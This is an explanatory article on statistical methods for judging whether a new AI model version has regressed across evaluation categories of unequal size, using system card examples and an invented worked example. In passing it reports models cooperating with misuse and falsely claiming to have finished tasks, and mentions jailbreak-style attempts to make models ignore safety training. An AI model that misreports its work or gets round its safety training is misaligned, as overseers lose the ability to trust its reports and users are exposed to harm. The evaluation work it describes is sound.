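# Comparing AI model versions across many evaluation categories with unequal measurement uncertainty

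## What is compared when a new model version is evaluated

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few weeks or months. Before a release, the developer runs the new and old versions through the same tests and compares the results. Some tests measure capabilities, such as writing code or answering medical questions, and others measure safety, such as whether the model refuses to help plan a violent crime. Developers publish many of the results in a document called a system card.

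Readers of a system card often want to know whether the new model does worse than the previous one on anything. This is harder to tell than it looks because tests range from a few dozen questions to thousands. A three-point fall on a 4,000-question test is usually good evidence of a decline, but on a 40-question test it means only about one more wrong answer.

### Scores, changes and standard errors

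A model version is a trained model in one fixed state, together with the settings under which people use it. Training produces many intermediate states, or snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results for the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise. Settings alone can change a score substantially. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model behaved appropriately in 69% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm when it had no standing instructions, and in 90% with the instructions Anthropic adds on its own website. A comparison of versions therefore has to hold settings fixed, since otherwise it partly measures the effect of the settings.

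An evaluation category is a group of test items that the developer scores together, such as self-harm prompts or a coding benchmark. An item may be a single prompt, a long conversation or a task on a computer. In the simplest case each item ends in a pass or a fail, and the score is the percentage of passes. The change in a category is the new version's score minus the old version's, in percentage points, so that a positive change is an improvement. (Some published measures run the other way, with lower numbers better, and a reader has to reverse the sign first.)

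When both versions are tested on the same items, the change in score depends only on the items that one version passes and the other fails. If 10 of a category's 100 items go from pass to fail and 6 go from fail to pass, the score falls by four percentage points. The other 84 items don't affect the change, however hard or easy they are.

That measured change is an estimate of the true change, which is the change we would find if both versions answered an unlimited number of similar items, each many times. The two differ mainly because the developer tested only a sample of the possible items and because a language model's answers are partly random, so running the same item again can give a different result. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured change and the true one. As a rule of thumb, the range within two standard errors of the measured change contains the true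 change about 95% of the time. Statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval. They call a change statistically significant if, when the true change is zero, chance would produce a change at least that large less than 5% of the time, by convention.

The prior is the probability distribution a developer assigns to the true change in a category before using that category's own data. A developer who has watched twenty releases in which safety categories rarely moved by more than two points would start with a prior concentrated near zero. They would be somewhat suspicious of a measured ten-point fall in a small category. A colleague who knew that the latest training run had dropped safety examples on that category's subject would start with a different prior and find the same fall easier to believe.

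### Why some categories are small

Items differ greatly in the resources needed to write, run and grade them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and on a fairness test of just over 600 prompts. Sets of this size are practical when each item is a short exchange that another model can grade.

Agentic tasks, in which the model acts through software tools over many steps, cost far more per item. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one model investigates another in simulated scenarios, sometimes with real tools on isolated computers, and a single session can contain dozens of conversations. Items that need expert authors are also expensive. In Anthropic's multi-turn safety tests, policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model then plays that user.

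The results for suicide and self-harm show the effect on precision. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate for Opus 5 of 99.28% (± 0.20%) on single prompts and 69% (± 9%) on multi-turn conversations about the same subject. The table captions do not define the ± figure. If it is half the width of a 95% interval and responses are independent, the figures imply roughly 6,900 single-turn responses and 100 conversations. If it is one standard error, they imply about 1,800 and 26. Either way, the single-turn test has almost seventy times as much data.

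Some harms are also rare, so developers have few natural examples to use as test items. In a pilot for the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI took ordinary conversations with the previous model, had the new one rewrite the final reply, and estimated how often the result broke its policies. For extremism, it estimated that 99.9991% of replies were acceptable, or about one violation in 110,000. The most severe harms tend to be rare and to require experts to write the test items, so the categories that matter most for safety are often among those with the fewest items.

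### How developers report changes now

In the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.2 on nine categories of disallowed content. It describes the two as generally on par and names two statistically significant improvements, in nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm. Six of the nine scores fell. The largest fall was in violence, from 0.909 to 0.831. OpenAI does not comment on this 7.8-point drop, which is more than twice the size of the self-harm gain. The violence set may have been too small for the fall to be significant, or OpenAI may have listed only gains. Readers cannot tell which, because the card gives no item counts for these categories. If the two scores were independent, a fall of that size would be significant only with more than about 140 items.

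For image inputs, the same card describes a drop from 0.995 to 0.990 in the "harms-erotic" category as a minor regression of "low statistical significance". That phrase could mean that the result narrowly missed the conventional 5% threshold or that it missed by a wide margin. OpenAI's later wording is often clearer. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the regression on hateful image inputs "is not statistically significant". That card also gives 95% confidence intervals for one group of results, those from a fixed set of attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safety training.

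OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) states that regressions are not statistically significant "for most categories". This implies that some were significant, but OpenAI does not name them. Candidates include extremism, where the score fell from 1.000 to 0.925, and hate, where it fell from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI traced the hate result to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. Finding that cause required reading the failed items, because a significance test cannot show why a score fell.

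The April card also repeats the March comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The scores for GPT-5.4 are the same in both cards, but several scores for GPT-5.2 differ. The changes below are the differences between the two models' scores within each card.

| Category | Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, March card | Same change, April card |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violent illicit behaviour | -0.8 | -0.4 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | +7.7 | +0.7 |
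| Harassment | -2.0 | -2.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate | -3.6 | +1.6 |
| Self-harm | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| Violence | -7.8 | -4.6 |
| Sexual | -2.8 | -0.7 |
| Sexual/minors | -2.5 | +1.8 |

The difference changed sign in two categories. The gain in nonviolent illicit behaviour, one of the two that OpenAI had called significant in March, shrank to less than a point. OpenAI warns that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of older models and that the evaluations vary somewhat. But a standard error that covers only the choice of items and the randomness of the answers would not have led anyone to expect a seven-point shift in the baseline. It is therefore best to compare two versions only within one table, preferably using runs made at the same time with the same grader.

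OpenAI is most explicit in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to the models in ChatGPT. It defines "comparably" as "no statistically significant difference" and lists gore and sexual content as the exceptions for GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two models. It also reports a significant regression on self-harm in simulated conversations, from 0.967 to 0.901, but says it saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the model on live traffic.

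Item counts are missing here too, but they can sometimes be inferred from the scores. Across six models, the extremism column contains only the values 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which match 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53. A multiple of 53 would also fit, but if the set did have 53 items, the 3.7-point fall between GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor was a difference of two passes. The April fall from 1.000 to 0.925 would be four items on a set of that size, all changing from pass to fail, since a perfect score leaves no room for improvement.

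The minimum number of comparisons is easier to work out. The August card has 21 rows of safety categories, counting disallowed content, tests for users under 18, image inputs and simulated conversations. With two new models, that makes at least 42 comparisons in which a new model could look worse. Beside these tables, OpenAI does not name the significance test it used or mention any adjustment for the number of categories it tested. Outsiders also cannot know how many other categories the company examined and left out.

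For its behavioural audit of Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 sessions per model, sampling each of about 1,600 scenarios twice. A judge model scored each session on "several dozen dimensions", including fraud, deception of users and help with biological weapons. The charts show 95% confidence intervals, so readers can see which differences are large compared with the noise. Anthropic found no significant regressions in overall harmful behaviour and misuse. Opus 5 scored slightly higher for harmful sexual content than an earlier model, Mythos 5, but its score was within the noise of two other recent models.

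The judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, regardless of topic, so the dimensions have almost equal numbers of scored sessions. The amount of information still varies by dimension. For example, a conversation about personal finance is scored for harmful sexual content and will almost always come out clean. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models.

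The summaries of Anthropic's cards use looser language than the charts, with words such as "slight" and "minor" that describe the size of a change but not how well the developer measured it. The summary for Sonnet 5 mentions "a few minor regressions" among mostly improved alignment measures. In September 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily, but was less likely to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

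Small samples are also a problem in other parts of these documents. The web edition of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cautions that one detection rate in its tests of the model's written reasoning is based on relatively few positive samples.

### A worked example

Published cards seldom give item counts, and the ones described here don't report flips, so the table below uses an invented example to show how the methods work. A developer has tested an old and a new version on eight categories, giving each item once to each version. Category H is a severe safety category, where a single failure in real use could do grave harm. The change is the number of items that got better minus the number that got worse, as a percentage of all items. The standard error here is the square root of the number of flips, also as a percentage of all items.

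| Category | Items | Got worse | Got better | Change (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4,000 | 224 | 176 | -1.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 4,000 | 190 | 210 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1,000 | 45 | 55 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1,000 | 52 | 48 | -0.4 | 1.0 |
| E | 250 | 10 | 15 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| F | 250 | 14 | 11 | -1.2 | 2.0 |
| G | 160 | 6 | 10 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| H | 40 | 4 | 0 | -10.0 | 5.0 |

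Across all categories, the new version gets 20 fewer of the 10,700 items right, a drop of about 0.2 points, and a developer could fairly describe it as on par with the old one. Scores rose in four categories and fell in four. A and F both fell by 1.2 points, but the standard error for F is four times that for A, so F could plausibly have truly improved.

Rows A and H stand out. H fell by ten points and A by only 1.2, and H is the category where failures do the most damage. But H's fall comes from just four items, and if two of them had gone the other way, its score would not have changed. A's fall is small, but it is based on 400 flips and is 2.4 standard errors below zero, compared with 2.0 for H. A developer with time to investigate only one before release has to decide which is more worrying.

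## Measuring the change in one category and its uncertainty

The standard errors in the worked example are this small because both versions answered the same items. They would usually be larger if each version had answered separate items.

### Separate items for each version

Suppose the old and new versions answered different items from the same pool. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If a version passes a share p of such items in the long run, its result on one item lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below the average with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, known as the variance, works out at p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. Variances of independent quantities add, even when we subtract one quantity from the other, so the standard error of the change is

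√( p_old(1 − p_old)/n_old + p_new(1 − p_new)/n_new )

When each version passes about half of its n items, the standard error of the change simplifies to √(0.5/n), which is 1.1 points for the 4,000 items in A and 11.2 points for the 40 items in H. A's fall of 1.2 points and H's fall of 10 points are each only about one standard error from zero, so neither is remarkable by this measure.

Readers of a system card that gives scores and item counts, but no item-by-item results, have to use this formula. Checking whether error bars overlap is an even stricter test. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 2.8 times the standard error from this formula, so bars in a chart such as Anthropic's can overlap even when the difference between two models is statistically significant.

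### The same items for both versions

Developers can do much better by giving both versions the same items. Score each item +1 if it got better, −1 if it got worse and 0 if it stayed the same. The change is the average of these numbers. Let f be the flip rate, meaning the share of items that flipped in either direction, and let d be the change written as a fraction. Squaring turns every flip into 1 and leaves the other items at 0, so the average square is f and the variance is f − d². The standard error is then √((f − d²)/n). If there is no true change, d is zero and only the flips remain:

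standard error = √(f/n)

The flip rate is 10% in both A and H.

| Category | Items | Unpaired standard error at 50% accuracy | Paired standard error | Change in paired standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4,000 | 1.1 | 0.5 | -2.4 |
| H | 40 | 11.2 | 5.0 | -2.0 |

Keeping the d² term would lower the figure for H only to 4.7 points. Pairing has cut the variance to a fifth, the same reduction the developer would have gotten by using five times as many items.

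Pairing does not always help this much. If two versions answered independently at 50% accuracy, they would disagree on half the items, and pairing would not reduce the variance. At 89% accuracy, independent answers would disagree on only 20% of items, so a flip rate of 10% would halve the variance. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that pairing typically halves the variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the standard error of the difference between a model with 50% accuracy and a similar competitor is about 6 points unpaired and about 4 paired. Wang expects larger gains when the two models are closely related, as successive versions often are.

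Much of the current advice on error bars goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The paper treats the items in a test as a random sample from a large pool of possible items, so the standard error describes the model's underlying skill and not just its score on those items. This assumption is an idealisation, because experts write most safety items deliberately. A developer who cares only about a fixed list, such as 40 known attacks that the model must resist, doesn't need to count the choice of items as noise.

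Miller also shows how to calculate in advance what size of change a test can detect. In one of his examples, a developer needs about 969 items to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, using a 5% significance threshold. Under the same conditions, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors. In the worked example, that is 1.4 points for A and 14 points for H, so a true fall of five points in H would usually go undetected.

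### Counting flips exactly

These calculations assume that the measured change follows a normal distribution. This approximation is good for A, which has 400 flips, but worse for H, whose four flips can split in only five ways.

McNemar's test, published in 1947 for this kind of data, uses only the items on which the two versions disagree. If there is no true change, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The chance that all four flips in H are for the worse is therefore (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. This is the exact one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed. The normal approximation, with H at 2.0 standard errors below zero, gives 0.023. A developer with a 5% threshold would therefore flag H using the approximation but not the exact test.

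With four flips, the lowest one-sided p-value the exact test can give is 0.0625, so it could not have flagged H at the 5% level whichever way the flips went. Getting below 5% takes at least five flips, all for the worse, or six if the test also counts equally large improvements. A non-significant result is therefore very weak evidence that a small category has not got worse. Some statisticians prefer the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and is 0.031 for H. The evidence that H got worse is borderline, and which side of 5% a particular method puts it on should not matter much.

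For A, the one-sided p-value is about 0.008 with the normal approximation and 0.009 with the exact test, so the choice of method hardly matters. Researchers commonly use the exact test below 25 flips, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does. Above that, they use an approximation with a small correction, in which they subtract one from the gap between the two flip counts, square the result and divide by the number of flips.

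Even a small test can give convincing evidence if most of the items whose results change do so in the same direction. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one. These nine changes give a two-sided p-value of 0.039.

OpenAI's April result for extremism, where the earlier score was perfect and could only fall, may be a real counterpart to H. If the set had 53 items, four flipped and the one-sided p-value is again 0.0625. If it had 106, eight flipped and the p-value is 0.004.

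### Small categories and scores near 100%

The normal approximation also produces poor intervals for the scores themselves. When a version passes every item, the formula p(1 − p)/n gives a standard error of zero, but 40 passes out of 40 don't prove that the model never fails. The paired formula likewise gives zero when there are no flips, even though zero flips in 40 items is compatible with a true flip rate of about 7%.

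In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation for large samples, contain the true value. For each kind of comparison, they drew 100 true pass rates and simulated 200 tests per rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 items, for a total of 80,000 tests. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

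That average covers pass rates of every size, and the problem is worse near 100%, where safety scores tend to be. A model with a true pass rate of 99% will pass every item on a 100-item test about 37% of the time. When it does, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and excludes the true rate, so its coverage is about 63%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from that pass rate instead of from the measured score. For 40 passes out of 40, the interval runs from 91.2% to 100%. A Bayesian alternative starts from a prior over the pass rate and updates it with the counts. With a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate as equally likely, the lower end for 40 out of 40 is 91.4%. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that puts more weight near 0 and 100%, gives 94.0%.

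Bowyer and colleagues found that both Wilson and uniform-prior intervals had close to the right coverage for a single score. For paired comparisons with few items, only the Bayesian methods did well. The simulation somewhat favoured those methods because it drew the true pass rates from the distribution they used as a prior. With other distributions, the Bayesian methods' coverage was generally still at least as good as that of normal intervals. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work well with thousands of items.

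Robert Newcombe, a medical statistician, devised a method that uses the two versions' Wilson intervals to build an interval for a paired change. If the old version passed all 40 items in H and the new one passed 36, his method gives an interval of −23 to +1 points, while the normal approximation gives −20 to just below 0. Newcombe's interval extends further towards serious harm, which matters more for H than whether it includes zero.

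When failures are rare, percentage points can also obscure the size of a change. If failures rise from 10 to 20 in 10,000 prompts, the score drops by only 0.1 points, but users will see twice as many failures. It is better to measure the change as the natural logarithm of the ratio of failure counts. If each version is tested on separate prompts, the standard error of this logarithm is roughly √(1/10 + 1/20), or 0.39. Converting back to a ratio gives a 95% interval of 0.9 to 4.3, so the failure rate may have quadrupled or may not have risen at all.

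With paired items, the corresponding quantity is the ratio of worsened to improved items. For A this ratio is 1.27, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.55. For H it is infinite, because all four items that flipped got worse. A common fix is to add half an item to each count, which gives a ratio of 9 and an interval from about 0.5 to 170. Log scales suit large categories with rare failures, but they can't make up for having only four flips.

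### Answers that vary from run to run

Some verdicts would have flipped even without a new version. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports results from giving Claude Opus 5 the same 18 flawed problems twice. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict flipped on seven of the 18 (39%). On another set of 20 flawed problems, which it nearly always failed to reject, only one verdict flipped.

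Repeated answers make it possible to separate this randomness from lasting differences between the versions. Miller splits the variance of an item's measured change into three parts. One is ω², the variance across items in the true difference between the two versions' pass rates. The other two, σ²_old and σ²_new, are the average variances of each version's answers when the same item runs again. If each version answers every item K times, the standard error is

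√( (ω² + σ²_old/K + σ²_new/K) / n )

When each version answers each item once, the three parts add up to f − d², so the flip formula already includes the randomness of the answers. More answers per item reduce that randomness but do not change ω². Suppose that, of the 10% flip rate in H, eight percentage points come from random answers and two from lasting differences between the versions. Ten answers per item would reduce the standard error from 5.0 to 2.6 points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 2.2, and the developer would need new items to reduce it further.

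If a model answers each of 40 items ten times, a developer should average the answers to each item first and then calculate the standard error across the 40 averages. Treating the 400 answers as separate results would overstate the precision, because the ten answers to each item are not independent.

How much it helps to repeat each question depends on how much of the variance comes from sampling answers rather than choosing questions. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) tested four open models on question answering in several languages, with five answers per question. The choice of questions moved a model's score by about 0.6 to 1.2 points on average, and the sampling of answers by about 0.4 to 0.8. For differences between models, Wang found that sampling noise was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. The two results are compatible because pairing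 cancels much of the variation in question difficulty, which affects both models, but not the randomness of their separate answers. In Wang's HumanEval example, combining pairing with averaging cut the standard error from 6 points to between 1 and 2.

Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The test would then measure a model that behaves differently from the one people use, and the noise might increase. In Miller's example, pass probabilities on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and setting the temperature to zero turns each of them into a certain pass or a certain fail. This triples the variance from the choice of items, which repeated answers cannot reduce.

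### Related items

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. But test writers often produce several items from one source, such as questions about the same passage or variants of one harmful request, and a version that fails one variant will often fail the rest. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related items as the independent unit. For a paired comparison, assuming no true change, one calculates the clustered standard error by squaring the net number of flips in each group, adding the squares, taking the square root of the sum and dividing that root by the total number of items.

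Suppose the 40 items in H consist of ten requests, each in four wordings. If the four worsened items come from four different requests, the standard error is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/40, or 5 points, as before. If they are all wordings of one request, the developer has seen only one request go wrong. The standard error is then √(4²)/40, or 10 points, which puts the fall only one standard error from zero. The developer can tell which case applies by reading the four items.

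The adjustment for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error of one model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing several problems from the same template on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score varied by 2.7 points between repeated draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score just 51% of the time. A standard approximation predicts that such grouping increases the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group (here, problems per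 template) and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group.

Clustered methods are unreliable when there are few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates to build the intervals, coverage on the ten-template sets rose only to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the same method had zero coverage when all the tasks came from a single repository, because one group contains no information about differences between groups. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data and using it to widen the ordinary intervals, which brought coverage for average scores to between 93% and 98%. A developer with a small category could likewise estimate ρ from past releases.

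Often nobody has recorded which items are related. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026 workshop paper) infers the groups from the text. Its method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups prompts with similar numbers, and gives each group one pass rate. For four sets of adversarial prompts and two small models, the paper estimates that standard methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same were true of H, its standard error would be between 5.7 and 11.8 points.

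Their method also reduced prediction error by 4% to 73%. However, its intervals are less useful for judging a change, because the model averages over the groups that happen to be in the test and leaves out the uncertainty about which other groups a new test might contain. Several of its intervals are therefore narrower than the ordinary ones, even though it finds fewer independent prompts. The method also gives each group equal weight, which can change the score. On one set, the score was 31% when groups were ignored and 25% or 26% with the new method.

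### Errors by the grader

A grader, whether a person or another model, sometimes fails a good answer or passes a bad one. If these mistakes are random, they create flips on items where nothing changed and make a true change look smaller.

If a grader marks 5% of correct answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers correct, with independent errors for each version, a true flip rate of 10% is measured as 17.6%. This raises the standard error in H from 5.0 to 6.6 points. The expected size of a measured change also shrinks by a tenth. Having several graders mark each answer would reduce both effects, as long as the graders don't all make the same mistakes.

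Even a good grader can be too inaccurate to measure rare failures. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the grader wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures, about ten of every eleven reported failures will be mistakes. If the true failure rate doubled, the measured rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%. Checking every reported failure by hand is then better than adding prompts.

Grader mistakes can be systematic. Pairing cancels an error that the grader makes in the same way for both versions on the same item. But if the grader tends to mark down the new version's writing style, the error appears as a decline in the model. Testing more items doesn't remove this false decline; it only makes the estimate of it more precise.

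### Shifts that more items cannot reduce

A change of grader, prompt or scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) can shift the score of every item in a category at once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more items, repeated answers and randomly chosen prompt wordings reduces the noise they introduce. The effect of a particular scoring method or temperature shrinks only if the developer also tests under other methods and temperatures.

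If each item has its own randomly chosen prompt wording, the effects of wording add to the noise and average out over many items. But if one instruction introduces all 4,000 items, the developer has sampled only one wording, and adding more items doesn't reduce its effect.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording affects models' answers by adding typos, spaces, paraphrases and other changes that preserved the meaning of questions from existing tests. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly, and a single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so the estimated share of variance due to wording includes some sampling noise and is an upper bound.

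Models also differ in how sensitive they are to wording. On multiple-choice tests, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points and the score of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points. A developer who compared two such models under one wording could mistake that sensitivity for a difference in ability.

Sampling noise is also substantial in studies that repeat runs, though its share depends on the task and on how researchers divide the variance. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% to differences between whole runs but leaves about a quarter unexplained, which would include the randomness of individual answers. A developer therefore needs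 several wordings and several answers per wording to separate wording noise from sampling noise.

If changed test conditions typically move the measured change by s points, the total error is √(standard error² + s²). With s equal to one point, H's total error rises from 5.0 to 5.1 points, and its fall is still 2.0 times the error. A's total error rises from 0.5 to 1.1 points, and its fall drops from 2.4 times the error to 1.1 times. A small change in the test therefore matters more for the category with the most items. OpenAI's published baseline for nonviolent illicit behaviour moved by about seven points between two system cards. Before acting on A's 1.2-point fall, a developer would learn more by rerunning the old version with the current grader and prompts than by adding another 4,000 items.

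## Why categories are flagged when nothing has changed

A developer can calculate every standard error correctly and still flag categories that have not got worse. The simplest reason is that there are many categories.

### The number of tests

Suppose a rule wrongly flags an unchanged category 5% of the time. It leaves one unchanged category alone with probability 0.95 and, if the categories are independent, all m of them with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

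1 − 0.95^m

The chance of at least one false flag is 34% for eight categories and 64% for 20. For the 42 or more comparisons in OpenAI's August card, it would be at least 88% if nothing had changed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) notes that the expected number of false flags is one for every 20 tests. A developer who releases ten versions a year and tests each on eight categories should therefore expect about four false flags a year.

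These figures are lower for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly reports a decline only 2.5% of the time because half of its false flags are improvements. The chance of at least one false decline is then 18% for eight categories and 40% for 20. An exact test on flips also raises false flags less often than its nominal rate, because flips come in whole numbers. With the flip counts in the worked example, a one-sided exact test would raise at least one false flag 24% of the time instead of 34%. Category H adds nothing to that figure because its four flips can't reach the 5% level, even if all are declines.

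Categories are rarely independent. A grader biased against the new version's writing style may score it lower in all eight. The expected number of false flags stays at 0.4, but many releases have none and an occasional one has them in half the categories. Several flags at once are therefore weaker evidence of a real decline than if the categories were independent.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested whether particular kinds of prompt edit were associated with higher or lower accuracy on particular kinds of task. Of 60 tests, 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three, so some of the 11 are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones. Only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

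A published table can also understate the number of tests. If a developer looks at the results before deciding what to compare, the comparisons they could have made count too. Krishnamachari calls this problem by a common name, the garden of forking paths. In this situation, chance can easily produce results two standard errors from zero, according to *Good advice can do you bad* (2016), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

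Suppose the developer reads the four failures in H and notices that they all concern one method of attack, which 12 of the 40 prompts cover. If that method is scored as its own category, its score falls by 33 points. The pattern may be real and is worth investigating, but some subtopic will usually look bad by chance. If each of the eight categories could be split into five subtopics, there would be 40 possible comparisons and an 87% chance of at least one false flag.

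Trying several graders has a similar effect. If a developer scores a category with three graders and flags it when any of them shows a significant decline, the false-flag rate rises from 5% to as much as 14%. The actual rate will be lower because the graders mark the same answers and share some of the noise.

Choosing between training snapshots by score can make a new version appear to have declined when it hasn't. Suppose the old version had five snapshots, all equally good on H, and the developer released the one with the highest score. If each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 5, and the highest of the five scores will be about 4 points too high on average. A new version of equal quality will then seem to have fallen by about 4 points on average, and a rule with a nominal error rate of 5% will flag it about 17% of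 the time. Rerunning the old snapshot removes the part of this bias that comes from random variation in its answers, and testing both versions on new items removes the rest. Picking the new version's best snapshot has the opposite effect and can hide a real decline.

### Unequal noise

Many readers of a system card apply an informal rule, such as worrying about any drop of more than three points. Such a rule treats a three-point drop as equally surprising in every category. The table shows how often it would flag each category in the worked example if the category's true score had not changed.

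| Category | Items | Standard error (points) | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B | 4,000 | 0.5 | about 1 in a billion |
| C, D | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| E, F | 250 | 2.0 | 7% |
| G | 160 | 2.5 | 12% |
| H | 40 | 5.0 | 27% |

For H, three points is only 0.6 standard errors. The rule would raise at least one false flag in 44% of releases, and just over half of its false flags would be on H. It would also miss real declines in the large categories. If A truly fell by two points, or four standard errors, the rule would flag it only about 2% of the time.

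For the same reason, the smallest categories tend to appear at the top and bottom of a table ranked by change. If no category in the worked example had truly changed, H would have the best or worst result about two times in three. With equal standard errors, this would happen one time in four. In the actual table, the two smallest categories, H and G, have the worst and best results, respectively.

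*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) gives several examples of people misreading this pattern. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest are both mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West. Both groups have small populations, and in a county of 100 people, one death is enough to move the rate from among the lowest in the country to among the highest. Someone who looked only at the counties with the lowest rates might wrongly credit clean air and fresh food.

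Wainer and a colleague also looked at reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest (3% of the total), about four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Nine of the 50 worst schools were also among the 50 smallest. People who looked only at the best schools concluded that small schools were better, and by Wainer's account foundations spent more than a billion dollars on the idea. In a blog post, Gelman (2005) describes the same pattern in how much schools' scores change, which is closer to a comparison of model versions. Small differences between one year's pupils and the next move the average much more in a small school.

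Size can also have a real effect. Among Pennsylvania's older pupils, Wainer found small schools at both extremes again, but larger schools did better on average. Small test categories might similarly be more likely to have real declines, for instance because they cover difficult agentic tasks. Their presence at the bottom of the table is evidence of this only if they are missing from the top.

Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, worked out how strong the effect is when true values do differ. Applied to model versions, their formula uses the between-category spread τ, the standard deviation of the true changes across categories. If those changes are normally distributed around zero, a category's measured changes have a standard deviation of

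√(τ² + standard error²)

If τ is one point, the three-point rule would flag A about 0.4% of the time and H about 28%. H's rate is barely above the earlier 27% because real changes of this size add almost nothing to its noise.

Gelman and Price used the example of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes across 274 US counties, where surveyors had tested between one and 261 homes in each. They set a threshold that would highlight 10% of the counties on a map. Under their model, the measured level had about a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold in a county with one tested home and about a 7% chance in a county with 100, although the true levels in both came from the same distribution.

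A funnel plot shows this effect. Each category is a point, with its number of items on the horizontal axis and its measured change on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks zero change. Two pairs of curves, drawn 1.96 and 3.09 standard errors above and below that line, should contain 95% and 99.8% of unchanged categories. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the curves move closer together from left to right, like a funnel on its side. According to *Benchmarking survival outcomes*, a paper on comparing medical centres, the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed these plots as an alternative to league tables, and they are now the standard way to evaluate quality of care.

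In the worked example, the 95% limits are ±1.0 points for A and B, ±2.0 for C and D, ±3.9 for E and F, ±4.9 for G and ±9.8 for H. A and H are just below their lower limits, and the other six categories are within theirs. No category is outside its 99.8% limits, which are ±1.5 points for A and ±15.5 for H. If nothing had changed, two or more of eight independent categories would fall below their lower 95% limits only about 2% of the time, so the result is some evidence that at least one of the two declines is real.

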